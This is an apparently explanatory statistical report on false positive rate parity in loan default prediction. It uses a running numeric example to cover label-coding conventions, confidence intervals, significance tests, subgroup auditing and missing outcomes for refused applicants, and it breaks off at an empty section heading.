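# Equal false positive rates across groups in default prediction

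## What a false positive is when a lender predicts default

A lender makes a false positive when it predicts that someone will default on a loan they would have repaid. If the lender denies the loan because of this prediction, it loses a good customer, and the customer goes without the money. The lender's rule satisfies false positive rate parity if it makes this mistake for the same share of would-be repayers in every group. If it makes the mistake for one in ten would-be repayers in one group and one in five in another, it fails the condition.

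The idea became widely known through criminal justice. In 2016 journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Such a score violates the condition of equal false positive rates across groups, which *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) calls "predictive equality". The term also appears in research on credit.

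In credit, Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example from a software toolkit for measuring fairness, describes the loss to a refused applicant as the home he or she does not buy or the business he or she does not start. People disagree about what unequal false positive rates across groups mean. Some see them as a burden the lender ought to remove, some see them as a by-product of real differences in risk, and others see them as a sign that the lender has poor information about one of the groups. The disagreement is hard to follow without a fixed definition, because authors use "false positive" for two opposite mistakes.

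### From borrower data to a refusal

To build a default model, a modeller starts with the records of past borrowers whose loans are old enough to show whether they defaulted. The modeller finds the features associated with default and combines them into a formula that can score new people. VantageScore's *Lender FAQs* describe this process for one widely used American credit score. For version 4.0, the company took 45 million anonymised credit files from 2014 to 2016, 15 million from each of the three nationwide credit bureaus, and checked which borrowers defaulted within 24 months. It then used the attributes that best predicted default to build a score that ranks consumers by their probability of default.

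A lender's own model can use more than the credit file. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, list income, assets, occupation, payment data and contract terms such as loan size among the inputs. They assume that the bank leaves out the applicant's group, in keeping with banking regulation. The model turns the inputs into a probability of default. In this report's terms, the lender flags and refuses an applicant whose probability is above a cut-off, and lends to one whose probability is below it.

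Lenders can do more than grant or deny a loan. They can, for example, offer a longer term at a lower rate. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, observe that researchers usually leave out such options. This simplification matters less for the definition of a false positive than where the lender sets the cut-off. A false positive rate describes decisions, so the same predicted risks give different rates at different cut-offs. The lower the cut-off, the more people who would have repaid are denied loans.

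"Default" usually means that a loan becomes 90 days past due within two years. In *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024) count a mortgage as delinquent if it falls more than 90 days behind (three or more missed payments) within 24 months of the start of the loan. They say the most widely used credit scores predict the same outcome. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, also prefer a 90-day measure and follow borrowers for 24 months.

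Other work defines default differently. The hypothetical lender in Fairlearn's example declares default after 30 days. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, counts loans that the lender wrote off, whenever that happened. A borrower who falls 60 days behind and then catches up is a defaulter under the first definition and a repayer under the second. Someone who pays on time for two years and stops in the third is a repayer under the usual definition. False positive rates based on different definitions do not measure quite the same thing, even when the formula is identical.

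### The four outcomes

In this report, "positive" means "predicted to default", so a false positive is a borrower who repays after the model predicted default. A true positive is a borrower who defaults as predicted. A false negative is a borrower who defaults after the model predicted repayment, and a true negative is a borrower who repays as predicted.

Suppose a lender tests its model on 12,000 past borrowers, 10,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. All of them received loans, so the lender knows whether each one defaulted. The figures are invented, and later sections use the same example.

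| | A: repaid | A: defaulted | B: repaid | B: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default | 900 (false positives) | 600 (true positives) | 320 (false positives) | 280 (true positives) |
| Predicted to repay | 8,100 (true negatives) | 400 (false negatives) | 1,280 (true negatives) | 120 (false negatives) |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

The false positive rate of a group g is the share of its repayers whom the model flags:

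FPR(g) = P(predicted to default | repaid, group g) = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

For group A this is 900 out of 9,000, or 10 per cent. For group B it is 320 out of 1,600, or 20 per cent. The gap is 10 percentage points. A repayer in group B is twice as likely as a repayer in group A to meet a refusal. (With a sample of loans, each rate also carries a margin of error.)

Group B has the higher false positive rate, but group A fares worse when the same mistakes are counted in other ways. Group A has more false positives, 900 against 320, because it is five times as large. False positives also make up a larger share of its flagged borrowers. Of the 1,500 people flagged in group A, 60 per cent repaid, compared with about 53 per cent of the 600 flagged in group B. A refusal is therefore more likely to be a mistake in group A, even though people who would have repaid are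 more likely to be refused in group B. The false positive rate captures only the second of these differences, because its denominator is everyone in the group who repaid, not everyone who was flagged.

Real models can make this mistake far more often than the invented one. *CredWise* (2026) reports a test on loans from 2018 with a cut-off of 23 per cent predicted risk. Of 47,444 borrowers who did not default, the model flagged 16,342, a false positive rate of 34.4 per cent. It also flagged 5,749 of the 8,867 who did default, or 64.8 per cent. About three in four of the people it flagged had therefore repaid. This is largely because just under 16 per cent of borrowers defaulted. Repayers outnumbered defaulters by more than five to one, so even a moderate error rate among repayers produced many false positives.

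On average, the wrongly flagged borrowers in that test had larger loans, higher interest rates and more debt relative to income than the repayers whom the model passed, and so resembled people who default. If repayers like these are more common in one group than in another, the groups' false positive rates can differ even if the model doesn't use group membership as an input.

### What parity requires and what it leaves free

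Parity holds when the false positive rate is the same in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the condition as an equation in which denying the loan is action 1 and default is outcome 1:

Pr(denied | would repay, group) = Pr(denied | would repay)

Equal false positive rates mean that, among people who would repay, the lender refuses the same proportion of each group. For real applicants, this depends on whether they would have repaid if the lender had made the loan, which nobody observes for those it refused.

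The condition leaves a good deal open. Suppose that the model flagged only 160 of B's 1,600 repayers and still flagged 280 of its 400 defaulters. Both false positive rates would now be 10 per cent, and parity would hold. The lender would nevertheless refuse 22 per cent of group B and 15 per cent of group A. Group B would still default twice as often, at 20 per cent against 10. The model would catch 70 per cent of B's defaulters and 60 per cent of A's. Parity is compatible with all three differences, because all three depend on people whom the condition does not look at. (To reach 160 without losing any of the 280 the lender would need better predictions. If it simply raised B's cut-off, some of those defaulters would probably get loans too.)

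The second of these differences is usual in mortgage data. Among about 39 million American mortgages that Elzayn and colleagues matched to payment records, 8.3 per cent of Black borrowers and 2.3 per cent of White borrowers defaulted within two years. A lender can seek equal false positive rates without denying or removing the difference in default rates.

Parity requires groups to have the same false positive rate, but does not specify how high that rate should be. A lender satisfies it with a rate of 100 per cent by refusing everybody, or zero by refusing nobody. A lottery that turned away one applicant in ten would also satisfy it, but would be useless to the lender. Because parity only compares groups, judging the model also requires some measure of accuracy.

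Three other criteria compete with it in the literature, and the example shows how each one treats the same lender.

**Equal refusal rates**, also known as statistical or demographic parity, require the lender to refuse the same share of every group, whether or not the people in it would have repaid. The lender in the example would refuse 15 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, so it does not meet this criterion. It could do so by refusing any 300 members of group B instead of 600. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) uses a loan decision to illustrate a narrower version, which compares only applicants with the same credit score. The example does not include credit scores, so it cannot be used to test this version.

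**Equalised odds** requires equal true positive rates as well as equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require the prediction to be independent of the group among people with the same outcome, so the model must flag repayers at the same rate in every group, and defaulters likewise. The example fails both requirements because the model flags members of group B more often, both among repayers (a false positive rate of 20 per cent against 10) and among defaulters (a true positive rate of 70 per cent against 60).

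**Calibration** requires predicted risks to match actual default rates in each group. Of the people to whom the model gives a 10 per cent risk, 10 per cent should default in both group A and group B, and the same should hold for every other level of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a weaker definition, which requires only that people with the same score default at the same rate in each group, whatever that rate is.

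The table shows which borrowers were above the cut-off but not by how much, so we cannot tell from it whether the model is calibrated. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted, was 40 per cent in A and 46.7 per cent in B. Among those whom the model passed, 4.7 per cent defaulted in A and 8.6 per cent in B. These differences are consistent with calibration, because if B's flagged borrowers have higher predicted risks on average, a larger share of them will default even when every predicted risk is right. Perfectly calibrated risks could produce these counts with any cut-off between 9 and 40 per cent.

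In real data too, a model can be similarly calibrated across groups but have different error rates for them. Boddupalli trained a model on 1.34 million loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and found nearly identical calibration curves for borrowers in different income brackets, but the model correctly identified 72.8 per cent of low-income defaulters and only 56.0 per cent of high-income ones. When default rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy both calibration and equalised odds.

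### When "positive" means "will repay"

Many authors on credit reverse this coding, which changes every label but none of the decisions. They call repayment the positive outcome because it is the good one, so a positive prediction means that the applicant is predicted to repay.

| What happens | Label if "positive" is default (used here) | Label if "positive" is repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have repaid | False positive | False negative |
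| Refused, would have defaulted | True positive | True negative |
| Given a loan, defaults | False negative | False positive |
| Given a loan, repays | True negative | True positive |

Swapping "positive" and "negative" in a figure's name converts it from one convention to the other. The false positive rate in this report is the other convention's false negative rate, or 100 per cent minus its true positive rate. The true positive rate here is 100 per cent minus the other convention's false positive rate. Positive predictive value here is the other convention's negative predictive value.

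The running example shows how a reader can go wrong without this step. An author who treated repayment as the positive outcome would report true positive rates of 90 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. The false positive rates would be the shares of defaulters who received loans, 40 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. A reader who knew only that a high false positive rate is bad for applicants would wrongly conclude that group A was treated worse.

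The name given to a criterion also depends on which outcome counts as positive. Hardt and colleagues named equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", and one of their examples of the positive outcome was "not defaulting on a loan". They wanted people who pay back their loans to have the same chance of getting one, which is false positive rate parity as defined here. Hurlin and colleagues also treat repayment as the positive outcome, so for them "predictive equality" means that defaulters in each group are equally likely to receive a loan. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had used that term for innocent defendants whom a court detains, but when it is applied to credit with this coding, it no longer concerns applicants who are wrongly refused.

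The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* also counts repayment as the positive outcome, so an applicant who was refused but would have repaid is a false negative. It measures fairness by comparing true positive rates, and finds that applicants from low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods have a lower rate than other applicants at any single cut-off. If default is the positive outcome instead, these applicants have a higher false positive rate, because a larger share of those who would have repaid are refused. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, also treats a false positive as someone the score wrongly predicts will repay.

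Fairlearn, *CredWise* and Corbett-Davies and Goel treat default as the positive outcome, so their figures and formulas need no conversion. Blattner and Nelson use both conventions. They define a positive as a default in a note on how well one kind of default predicts another, but in the discussion of credit scores that follows, the true positive rate is the share of non-defaulters whom a lender approves. Schmidt and Stephens (2019), in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, describe a computer whose task is to find likely defaulters, yet they use "false positives" for people who looked like good risks and defaulted. A model's stated aim therefore does not show which outcome a source counts as positive.

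Mitchell and colleagues count a new arrest as the positive outcome in their bail example and repayment as the positive outcome in their lending example. The positive decisions are detention and a loan, respectively. They sensibly chose these definitions so that a decision is correct when it and the outcome are both positive or both negative. In the bail example, equal false positive rates protect people who would not have been rearrested by requiring that they be detained at the same rate in each group. In the lending example, equal rates mean that people who would default get loans at the same rate in each group.

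The most troublesome case is a study that keeps a criterion's name but reverses the coding. Boddupalli adopts equal opportunity from Hardt and colleagues as the main standard of fairness, but codes default as 1. The resulting gap of 16.86 points between low- and high-income borrowers therefore compares only defaulters, and means that the model lets a larger share of high-income defaulters through. The original criterion was meant to address how often the model flags low-income borrowers who repaid, which this gap does not measure. The gap among repayers may well run the same way, since a model that flags low-income defaulters more readily probably does the same to low-income repayers, but a reader would have to compute it from counts of repayers. Corbett-Davies and Goel kept the original idea and changed the wording instead. They treat refusal as the positive decision, so they describe equal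 opportunity as equal false positive rates.

Base rates also depend on whether default or repayment counts as the positive outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives a mortgage example in which two groups have "base rates" of 0.1 and 0.33. These are the shares who repaid on time, so the default rates are 90 and 67 per cent. Changing the convention does not affect the three rival criteria. Equal refusal rates mean equal approval rates, and equalised odds cover both kinds of error. Calibration also holds under either convention, because if 10 per cent of the people with a predicted default risk of 10 per cent default, the other 90 per cent repay, which matches their predicted chance of repayment. For everything else, the safest description names the people and the decision. Elzayn and colleagues do this when they describe one of their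 measures as the difference in denial rates for creditworthy borrowers, which means the same thing under either coding.

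## Estimating each group's false positive rate from a sample of loans

The rates of 10 and 20 per cent in the running example came from 12,000 past loans. Another 12,000 loans from the same lender would have given slightly different rates. The lender wants to know how often its model flags repayers in general, which a sample can only estimate, with a margin of error. Using the wrong denominator or misreading a test can lead to the wrong conclusion.

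### From the definition to an estimate

Let Y be 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays. Let Ŷ be 1 when the model predicts default and 0 when it predicts repayment, and let G be the borrower's group. The false positive rate of group g is then a conditional expectation:

FPR(g) = E[Ŷ | Y = 0, G = g]

Because Ŷ is always 0 or 1, its average over a set of people is simply the share of them whom the model flags. The same quantity can be written as a ratio of two ordinary expectations, each taken over all borrowers:

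FPR(g) = E[Ŷ(1 − Y)1{G = g}] ÷ E[(1 − Y)1{G = g}]

The term 1{G = g} equals 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else, while 1 − Y equals 1 for repayers and 0 for defaulters. The product in the numerator is therefore 1 only for a flagged repayer in group g, and its expectation is the probability that a random borrower is one. The denominator is the probability that a random borrower is a repayer in group g, flagged or not.

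To estimate the false positive rate from a sample, an analyst replaces each expectation with the average over the loans in the sample. For group B, the numerator is 320 ÷ 12,000, or 2.67 per cent, and the denominator is 1,600 ÷ 12,000, or 13.33 per cent. The 12,000 cancels, so the estimate is flagged repayers divided by repayers, 320 ÷ 1,600, or 20 per cent. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, write group averages in the same form, with any measure of performance in place of Ŷ.

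As the sample grows, each average approaches its expectation by the law of large numbers. The ratio therefore approaches the group's true false positive rate, as long as the group contains some borrowers who repay.

### What has to be true of the loans

The estimate approaches the right number only if the modeller did not use the sampled loans to build the model. A flexible model partly memorises the borrowers it learned from, so it makes fewer mistakes about them than about new applicants. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) need only predictions and outcomes on such held-out data from the lender, which they call an "audit trail". An outside auditor can therefore estimate the rates without seeing the model's workings.

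The lender must also fix the cut-off in advance. If it tries twenty cut-offs on a sample and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is small partly by luck and will probably be larger on the next sample.

Finally, the sample must represent the people about whom the lender wants to draw a conclusion. LinkedIn had difficulty with this when it measured how well a recommendation system served six racial and ethnic groups. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that every group scored below 80 per cent of the overall figure, which could not happen if the six groups made up the whole population. The likely reason is that the group figures left out members outside the United States and in some American states. The problem is more serious for a lender, which never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

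### The margin of error

Suppose that a group has n repayers in the sample and that the model flags each of them with probability f, independently of the others. For one repayer, Ŷ has variance f(1 − f). This is because Ŷ² equals Ŷ when Ŷ is 0 or 1, so the variance E[Ŷ²] − (E[Ŷ])² comes to f − f². The average of n independent values has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error:

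SE = √(f(1 − f) ÷ n)

The group's true false positive rate, f, is unknown, so the analyst uses the estimated rate instead. The sample size, n, counts only the group's repayers, because data on defaulters don't show how the model classifies people who repay.

The standard error of the false positive rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 9,000), or 0.32 percentage points, for group A and √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,600), or 1 point, for group B. The two groups contain different people, so the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.32² + 1²), or 1.05 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated 10-point gap, from 7.9 to 12.1 points.

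Now suppose that the sample had contained only 100 repayers from group B, 20 of them flagged. The estimated gap would still be 10 points, but the interval would run from about 2 to 18. The lender could not tell a slight difference from a very large one. Group A's 9,000 repayers would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. To know group B's rate to within one point either way, the lender would need about 6,100 of its repayers. (The *CredWise* test had 47,444 repayers in all, enough to pin down its overall rate of 34.4 per cent to within about 0.4 points.)

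The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a sample contained 20 repayers from some group and the model flagged none of them, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as though the rate were known exactly. Yet a model with a true rate of 10 per cent would flag nobody in such a sample about 12 per cent of the time. Statisticians have other intervals for these cases, but they are still wide with only 20 repayers.

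### Dividing by the wrong total

The commonest way to get the rate itself wrong is to divide by everyone in the group.

| Flagged repayers divided by | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers in the group (the false positive rate) | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Everyone in the group | 9% | 16% | 7 points |
| Everyone flagged in the group | 60% | 53.3% | −6.7 points |

The middle row is the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that repays (10 per cent × 0.9 for group A and 20 per cent × 0.8 for group B). Treating it as the false positive rate therefore understates the rate by the largest proportion in the group with the highest default rate. If both groups had a true false positive rate of 10 per cent, this mistake would give 9 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B, and group A would seem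 to fare worse.

Osoba and colleagues make this error in a published paper. They define a metric called "equal revocation of opportunity", which is meant to show whether wrong flags fall equally on every group. Their formula for the false positive rate divides the number of people the model wrongly flagged by the number of people in the group, when it should divide by the number who repaid. They use the same denominator in a version for people whose group is uncertain. The error does not affect their production results, which concern other metrics. But a lender that copied the formula would understate the gap whenever the group with more false positives also had more defaults, as group B does.

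*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) contains a related mistake. Its printed definition for comparing two groups' accuracy among people with the same outcome takes a rate that is already conditional on the outcome and divides it again by the size of the group. For repayers in the running example, this would give a ratio of 5, but the correct ratio of approval rates is 80 per cent to 90 per cent, or 0.89. The theorem that follows uses the correct quantity. Trying a formula on a small table of counts takes a minute and reveals both mistakes.

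### Testing whether the gap is zero

A significance test measures how surprising the observed gap would be if the true rates were equal. The two-proportion z-test pools the repayers of both groups. In the example, the model flagged 1,220 of the 10,600 repayers, or 11.5 per cent. If that were the true rate in both groups, the gap would have a standard error of 0.87 percentage points. The observed gap of 10 points is 11.5 standard errors, far more than the 1.96 needed to reject equality at the 5 per cent level.

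The chi-squared test gives the same result by comparing counts. At a common rate of 11.5 per cent, the expected number of flagged repayers is about 1,036 in group A and 184 in group B. The model actually flagged 900 and 320. For each of the four cells (flagged and passed, in A and in B), the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The four results add up to about 133, which equals the square of the z-statistic and exceeds the rejection threshold of 3.84.

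In work for the journal *Management Science*, Hurlin and colleagues generalise the chi-squared test to six fairness criteria and apply it to gender. They use the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 consumer loans, 310 of them to women and 690 to men. Of these borrowers, 35 per cent of the women and 28 per cent of the men defaulted, which leaves 201 women and 499 men who repaid. The authors built six kinds of model, first with gender among the inputs and then without it. Because they treat repayment as the positive outcome, their test of "equal opportunity" is a test of false positive rate parity. It gave these p-values, where a value below 0.05 counts as a rejection:

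| Model | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.089 | 0.775 |
| Decision tree | 0.301 | 0.889 |
| Random forest | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| XGBoost (many small trees added together) | 0.0004 | 0.421 |
| Support vector machine | 0.168 | 0.518 |
| Neural network | 0.655 | 0.660 |

With gender as an input, only XGBoost failed the test of equal false positive rates, but all six models failed the test of equal refusal rates. A model can therefore refuse women and men at detectably different rates overall without a detectable difference among those who repaid. Without gender, no model failed the test of equal false positive rates, but the neural network still failed on refusal rates, both overall and within classes of similar applicants. These were the only two failures in the 36 tests without gender. Chance alone would produce about that many at the 5 per cent level, although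 both p-values were below 0.01.

Passing the test is weak evidence of parity. With 201 women and 499 men, the test would miss a true gap between rates of 15 and 10 per cent more than half the time. The models were also tested on the same loans used to build them, to keep enough observations. The main tables give p-values but not the rates, so a reader cannot see how large any undetected gaps might be.

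Lenders should worry most that changing a model's hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns, can change the test result. Hurlin and colleagues built a second decision tree without gender, and changed only the range of settings that the computer searched, such as how deep the tree could grow. The p-value for false positive rate parity fell from 0.889 to 0.010, while the share of borrowers classified correctly fell from 81.5 to 79.0 per cent. Both trees came from ordinary industry practice, and a lender could have deployed either. The test result therefore applies only to the particular tree tested, and a lender that retrains its model needs to test it again.

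To find out what made the second tree fail, Hurlin and colleagues gave every applicant the same value of one variable and repeated the test without changing the tree. For six variables, including credit history and the size of savings, some value made the difference between women and men statistically insignificant. The mildest change was to treat every applicant as having no telephone. The tree then passed every test, and its ability to rank borrowers by risk barely fell (from 0.839 to 0.833 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But they tried many values on the same loans and chose among those that passed. A value chosen this way will sometimes have passed by luck, so the repaired tree needs to be tested on new loans.

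They also studied credit card clients in Taiwan, this time with a separate test sample of 8,575. XGBoost again failed the parity test, although gender was not an input, and the other models passed. This is better evidence than the German result, because the sample is larger and was not used to train the models.

### Resampling, and borrowers with several loans

An analyst can also estimate the margin of error with the bootstrap, which needs no formula. The analyst draws 12,000 loans at random from the sample of 12,000, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some loans appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then computes the gap in the new sample and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. For a simple gap between two large groups, the interval should agree closely with the one from the formula. The bootstrap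 is more useful for complicated measures whose standard errors are hard to derive.

Osoba and colleagues use 1,000 resamples to compute an interval for each group's false positive rate, and report a disparity only if the intervals don't overlap. This rule misses real differences. Suppose two groups of 400 repayers have false positive rates of 10 and 15 per cent. Their intervals run from 7.1 to 12.9 and from 11.5 to 18.5 per cent. These overlap, so Osoba and colleagues would report no disparity. A test for a gap should use the interval for the gap itself, which here runs from 0.4 to 9.6 points and excludes zero.

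Both the simple formula and the ordinary bootstrap assume that loans are independent, as do Cherian and Candès and the empirical-likelihood papers discussed below. Loan data often violate this assumption, because one person may take out several loans, and a model that wrongly flags a borrower once will probably do so again. As an extreme case, suppose every repayer in the example had two loans with the same prediction and the same outcome. The 1,600 repaid loans in group B would then represent only 800 people, and the interval for the gap would widen from 7.9–12.1 to 7.1–12.9 points. Resampling borrowers instead of loans, and keeping each borrower's loans together, accounts for this dependence. The same borrower also should not appear in both the training data and the test data, because the test would then be a poor guide to how the model performs on new borrowers.

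### Differences, ratios and tolerances

False positive rates of 10 and 20 per cent differ by 10 points, as do rates of 40 and 50 per cent, but the ratio is 2 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Besse and colleagues derive confidence intervals for such ratios with the delta method, which approximates a ratio by a straight line near its estimated value. In the running example, the estimated ratio is 2 and the method gives an interval of about 1.8 to 2.2.

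However, the size of a ratio depends on whether it compares refusals or approvals. Group B's repayers are twice as likely as group A's to be refused (20 per cent against 10), but 0.89 times as likely to be approved (80 per cent against 90). The first ratio sounds severe, while the second would satisfy the "four-fifths" rule of thumb from American employment guidelines, under which a group's success rate should be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The difference is 10 percentage points either way, which is a good reason to report it along with the two rates.

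The four-fifths rule also shows why a threshold needs a margin of error. Using the German Credit data, Besse and colleagues compare the rates at which groups of different origin obtained credit, regardless of whether their members would have repaid. The ratio was 0.77, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8, but the interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be on either side of the threshold.

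Two groups almost never have exactly the same false positive rate, so a test of exact equality will reject equality over a gap of a tenth of a point if the sample is large enough. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance set beforehand. Someone has to choose that tolerance on grounds other than statistics. The gap in the running example exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, since its one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is 8.3 points. With only 100 repayers in group B, the lower bound would be 3.4 points, which is too low to conclude that the lender breached the tolerance, although a test of exact equality would still reject equality.

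The paper offers one procedure for certifying a breach and two for early warning. The certifying test raises a false alarm in at most about 5 per cent of large samples, and in far fewer when the true gap is well inside the tolerance. Under the paper's settings, the more sensitive early-warning test raises a false alarm in 12.6 per cent of samples when the gap sits exactly at the tolerance. That may be acceptable in exchange for missing fewer real breaches. A less attractive feature is that both early-warning tests raise alarms in 5 per cent of samples even when the gap is zero, however much data there is. These alarms carry no information about the gap, because they come from a component that compares two random halves of the same group, and the expected difference between the halves is zero whatever the gap.

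Tang and colleagues apply their tests to COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, using its positive predictive value instead of its false positive rate. Among people labelled high-risk, they estimate with 90 per cent confidence that the reoffending rate was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. This lower bound exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3. Cherian and Candès had found a lower bound of 1.87 points using a slightly larger set of the same records.

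The higher figure is not necessarily better. The newer method treats the white defendants' rate as known, and its theory requires any error in that rate to be negligible, but the rate is estimated from the same modest sample. The older method recalculates the rate in every resample. In the running example, treating group B's 20 per cent as exact would falsely narrow the interval for the gap between groups A and B from 7.9–12.1 to 9.4–10.6 points.

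### Many subgroups at once

A lender that checks men and women, several ethnic groups, several age bands and every combination of these makes dozens of comparisons. If 48 groups all had equal rates and an auditor tested each at the 5 per cent level, two or three would fail by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 91 per cent.

Cherian and Candès handle this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen limit, and flags the first k groups. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30, and the limit is 5 per cent. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure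 flags two groups. Testing each group separately at 5 per cent would flag four. The stricter Bonferroni rule, which uses a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 for every group, would flag only one.

Cherian and Candès searched the COMPAS records of 6,781 people for groups, defined by race, sex and age, whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. They limited false discoveries to 10 per cent. The procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Among black defendants, too, the high rates were concentrated among the young. An auditor who compared rates by race alone would have missed this and might have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

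These groups overlap, since a black woman under 25 also belongs to "women" and "under 25". Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure still works in large samples if each observation is a yes or a no, as it is for false positives, and the benchmark rate is known. Their simulations suggest that it also works when the auditor must estimate the benchmark. The two empirical-likelihood papers prove their versions only for groups that do not overlap.

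Declaring a group free of any serious disparity requires a stricter guarantee, because a false assurance can leave harm to people unnoticed. Cherian and Candès therefore compute bounds that hold for all groups at once. In each bootstrap sample, they measure how far each group's estimate differs from its original value, scale the differences so that tiny groups do not dominate, and record the largest. They use the distribution of these maxima to set the width of the bounds. In simulations with a target of 90 per cent, the bounds held for every group 88 to 91 per cent of the time with 1,600 observations, but only 81 to 87 per cent of the time with 100 or 200.

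Empirical likelihood is an alternative to resampling methods such as the bootstrap. To judge whether a group's true disparity could be, say, 3 points, the method weights the observations so that the weighted disparity is exactly 3 points, keeping the weights as nearly equal as possible. The more unequal the weights have to be, the less plausible the value. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* tested the method in simulations that measured prediction errors on a continuous scale. With two groups and 8,000 observations, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 95.0 per cent of samples, compared with 89.9 per cent for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 observations, the full method took 28 minutes, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, and a simplified version of empirical likelihood took about two seconds.

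The gain is smaller for false positive rates, because avoiding assumptions about the shape of the data helps little when every observation is 0 or 1. If the benchmark is also known, the weights depend only on how many repayers the model flagged, and the method reduces to the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for a proportion.

A more serious problem is that Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data fail to reject a disparity of zero. Suppose the running example had contained only 20 repayers from group B, four of them flagged. The gap would again be 10 points, with an interval from roughly −8 to 28. Because the interval includes zero, the rule would certify the model, although the data are also compatible with a gap of 25 points. The less data a lender collects about a group, the easier it is to pass. Cherian and Candès instead certify a group only when the data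 rule out a disparity larger than the tolerance. A lender with 20 repayers in a group could not meet that standard, and would have to collect more data or admit that it does not know whether the disparity is within the tolerance.

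## When refused applicants' outcomes or borrowers' groups are unknown

A lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can measure its false positive rate only among people who got loans. Many lenders also do not know their borrowers' race or ethnicity, so they cannot compare those groups without guessing who belongs to them. Data on more loans would make the estimates more precise but would not provide this missing information.

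### Borrowers and applicants

Researchers call the missing outcomes of refused applicants the selective labels problem. A "label" is the outcome that a model predicts. Let L be 1 for an applicant who received a loan and 0 for one who did not. Loan records give P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, L = 1, G = g), the rate among borrowers who repaid. The lender wants P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), the rate among all applicants who would repay.

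A group's false positive rate among all applicants is an average of the rates among borrowers and refused applicants, weighted by each set's share of the group's would-be repayers. Lenders refuse people who look risky, and a new model will probably flag many of the same people, so the rate among borrowers is usually too low. The error tends to be larger in a group where the lender refused a larger share of would-be repayers, so the gap between groups is distorted too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also notes that a disparity measured among accepted people leaves out any disparity among the rejected. Equal refusal rates are easier to check because they do not depend on repayment.

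One can think of a refused applicant's outcome as an unobserved fact or as something that exists only if the loan is made. Whether a person repays also depends on the size of the loan and the interest rate, so "would have repaid" has a definite meaning only for a particular loan. The calculations below assume that each refused applicant would either have repaid or have defaulted on the loan they asked for.

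### How wide the range can be

Suppose that the lender in the running example had also refused 1,200 members of group B, and that its new model flags 700 of them and passes 500. If a of the flagged people and b of the passed people would have repaid, group B's false positive rate among all applicants is

(320 + a) ÷ (1,600 + a + b)

The rate rises with each flagged person who would have repaid (a) and falls with each passed person who would have repaid (b). It is lowest when a is 0 and b is 500, at 320 ÷ 2,100, or about 15 per cent. It is highest when a is 700 and b is 0, at 1,020 ÷ 2,300, or about 44 per cent. The estimate from borrowers alone was 20 per cent.

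The model is right about every refused applicant at the bottom of the range and wrong about every one at the top. Both cases are extreme, but the loan records rule out neither, and a larger sample would not narrow the range.

The range for the gap is even wider. Suppose the lender had refused 1,500 members of group A and the new model flags 800 of them. Group A's rate is then between 9.3 and 17.3 per cent, and the gap is between −2.1 and 35.1 percentage points. The lender cannot tell which group has the higher rate without further assumptions.

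### Assumptions that narrow the range

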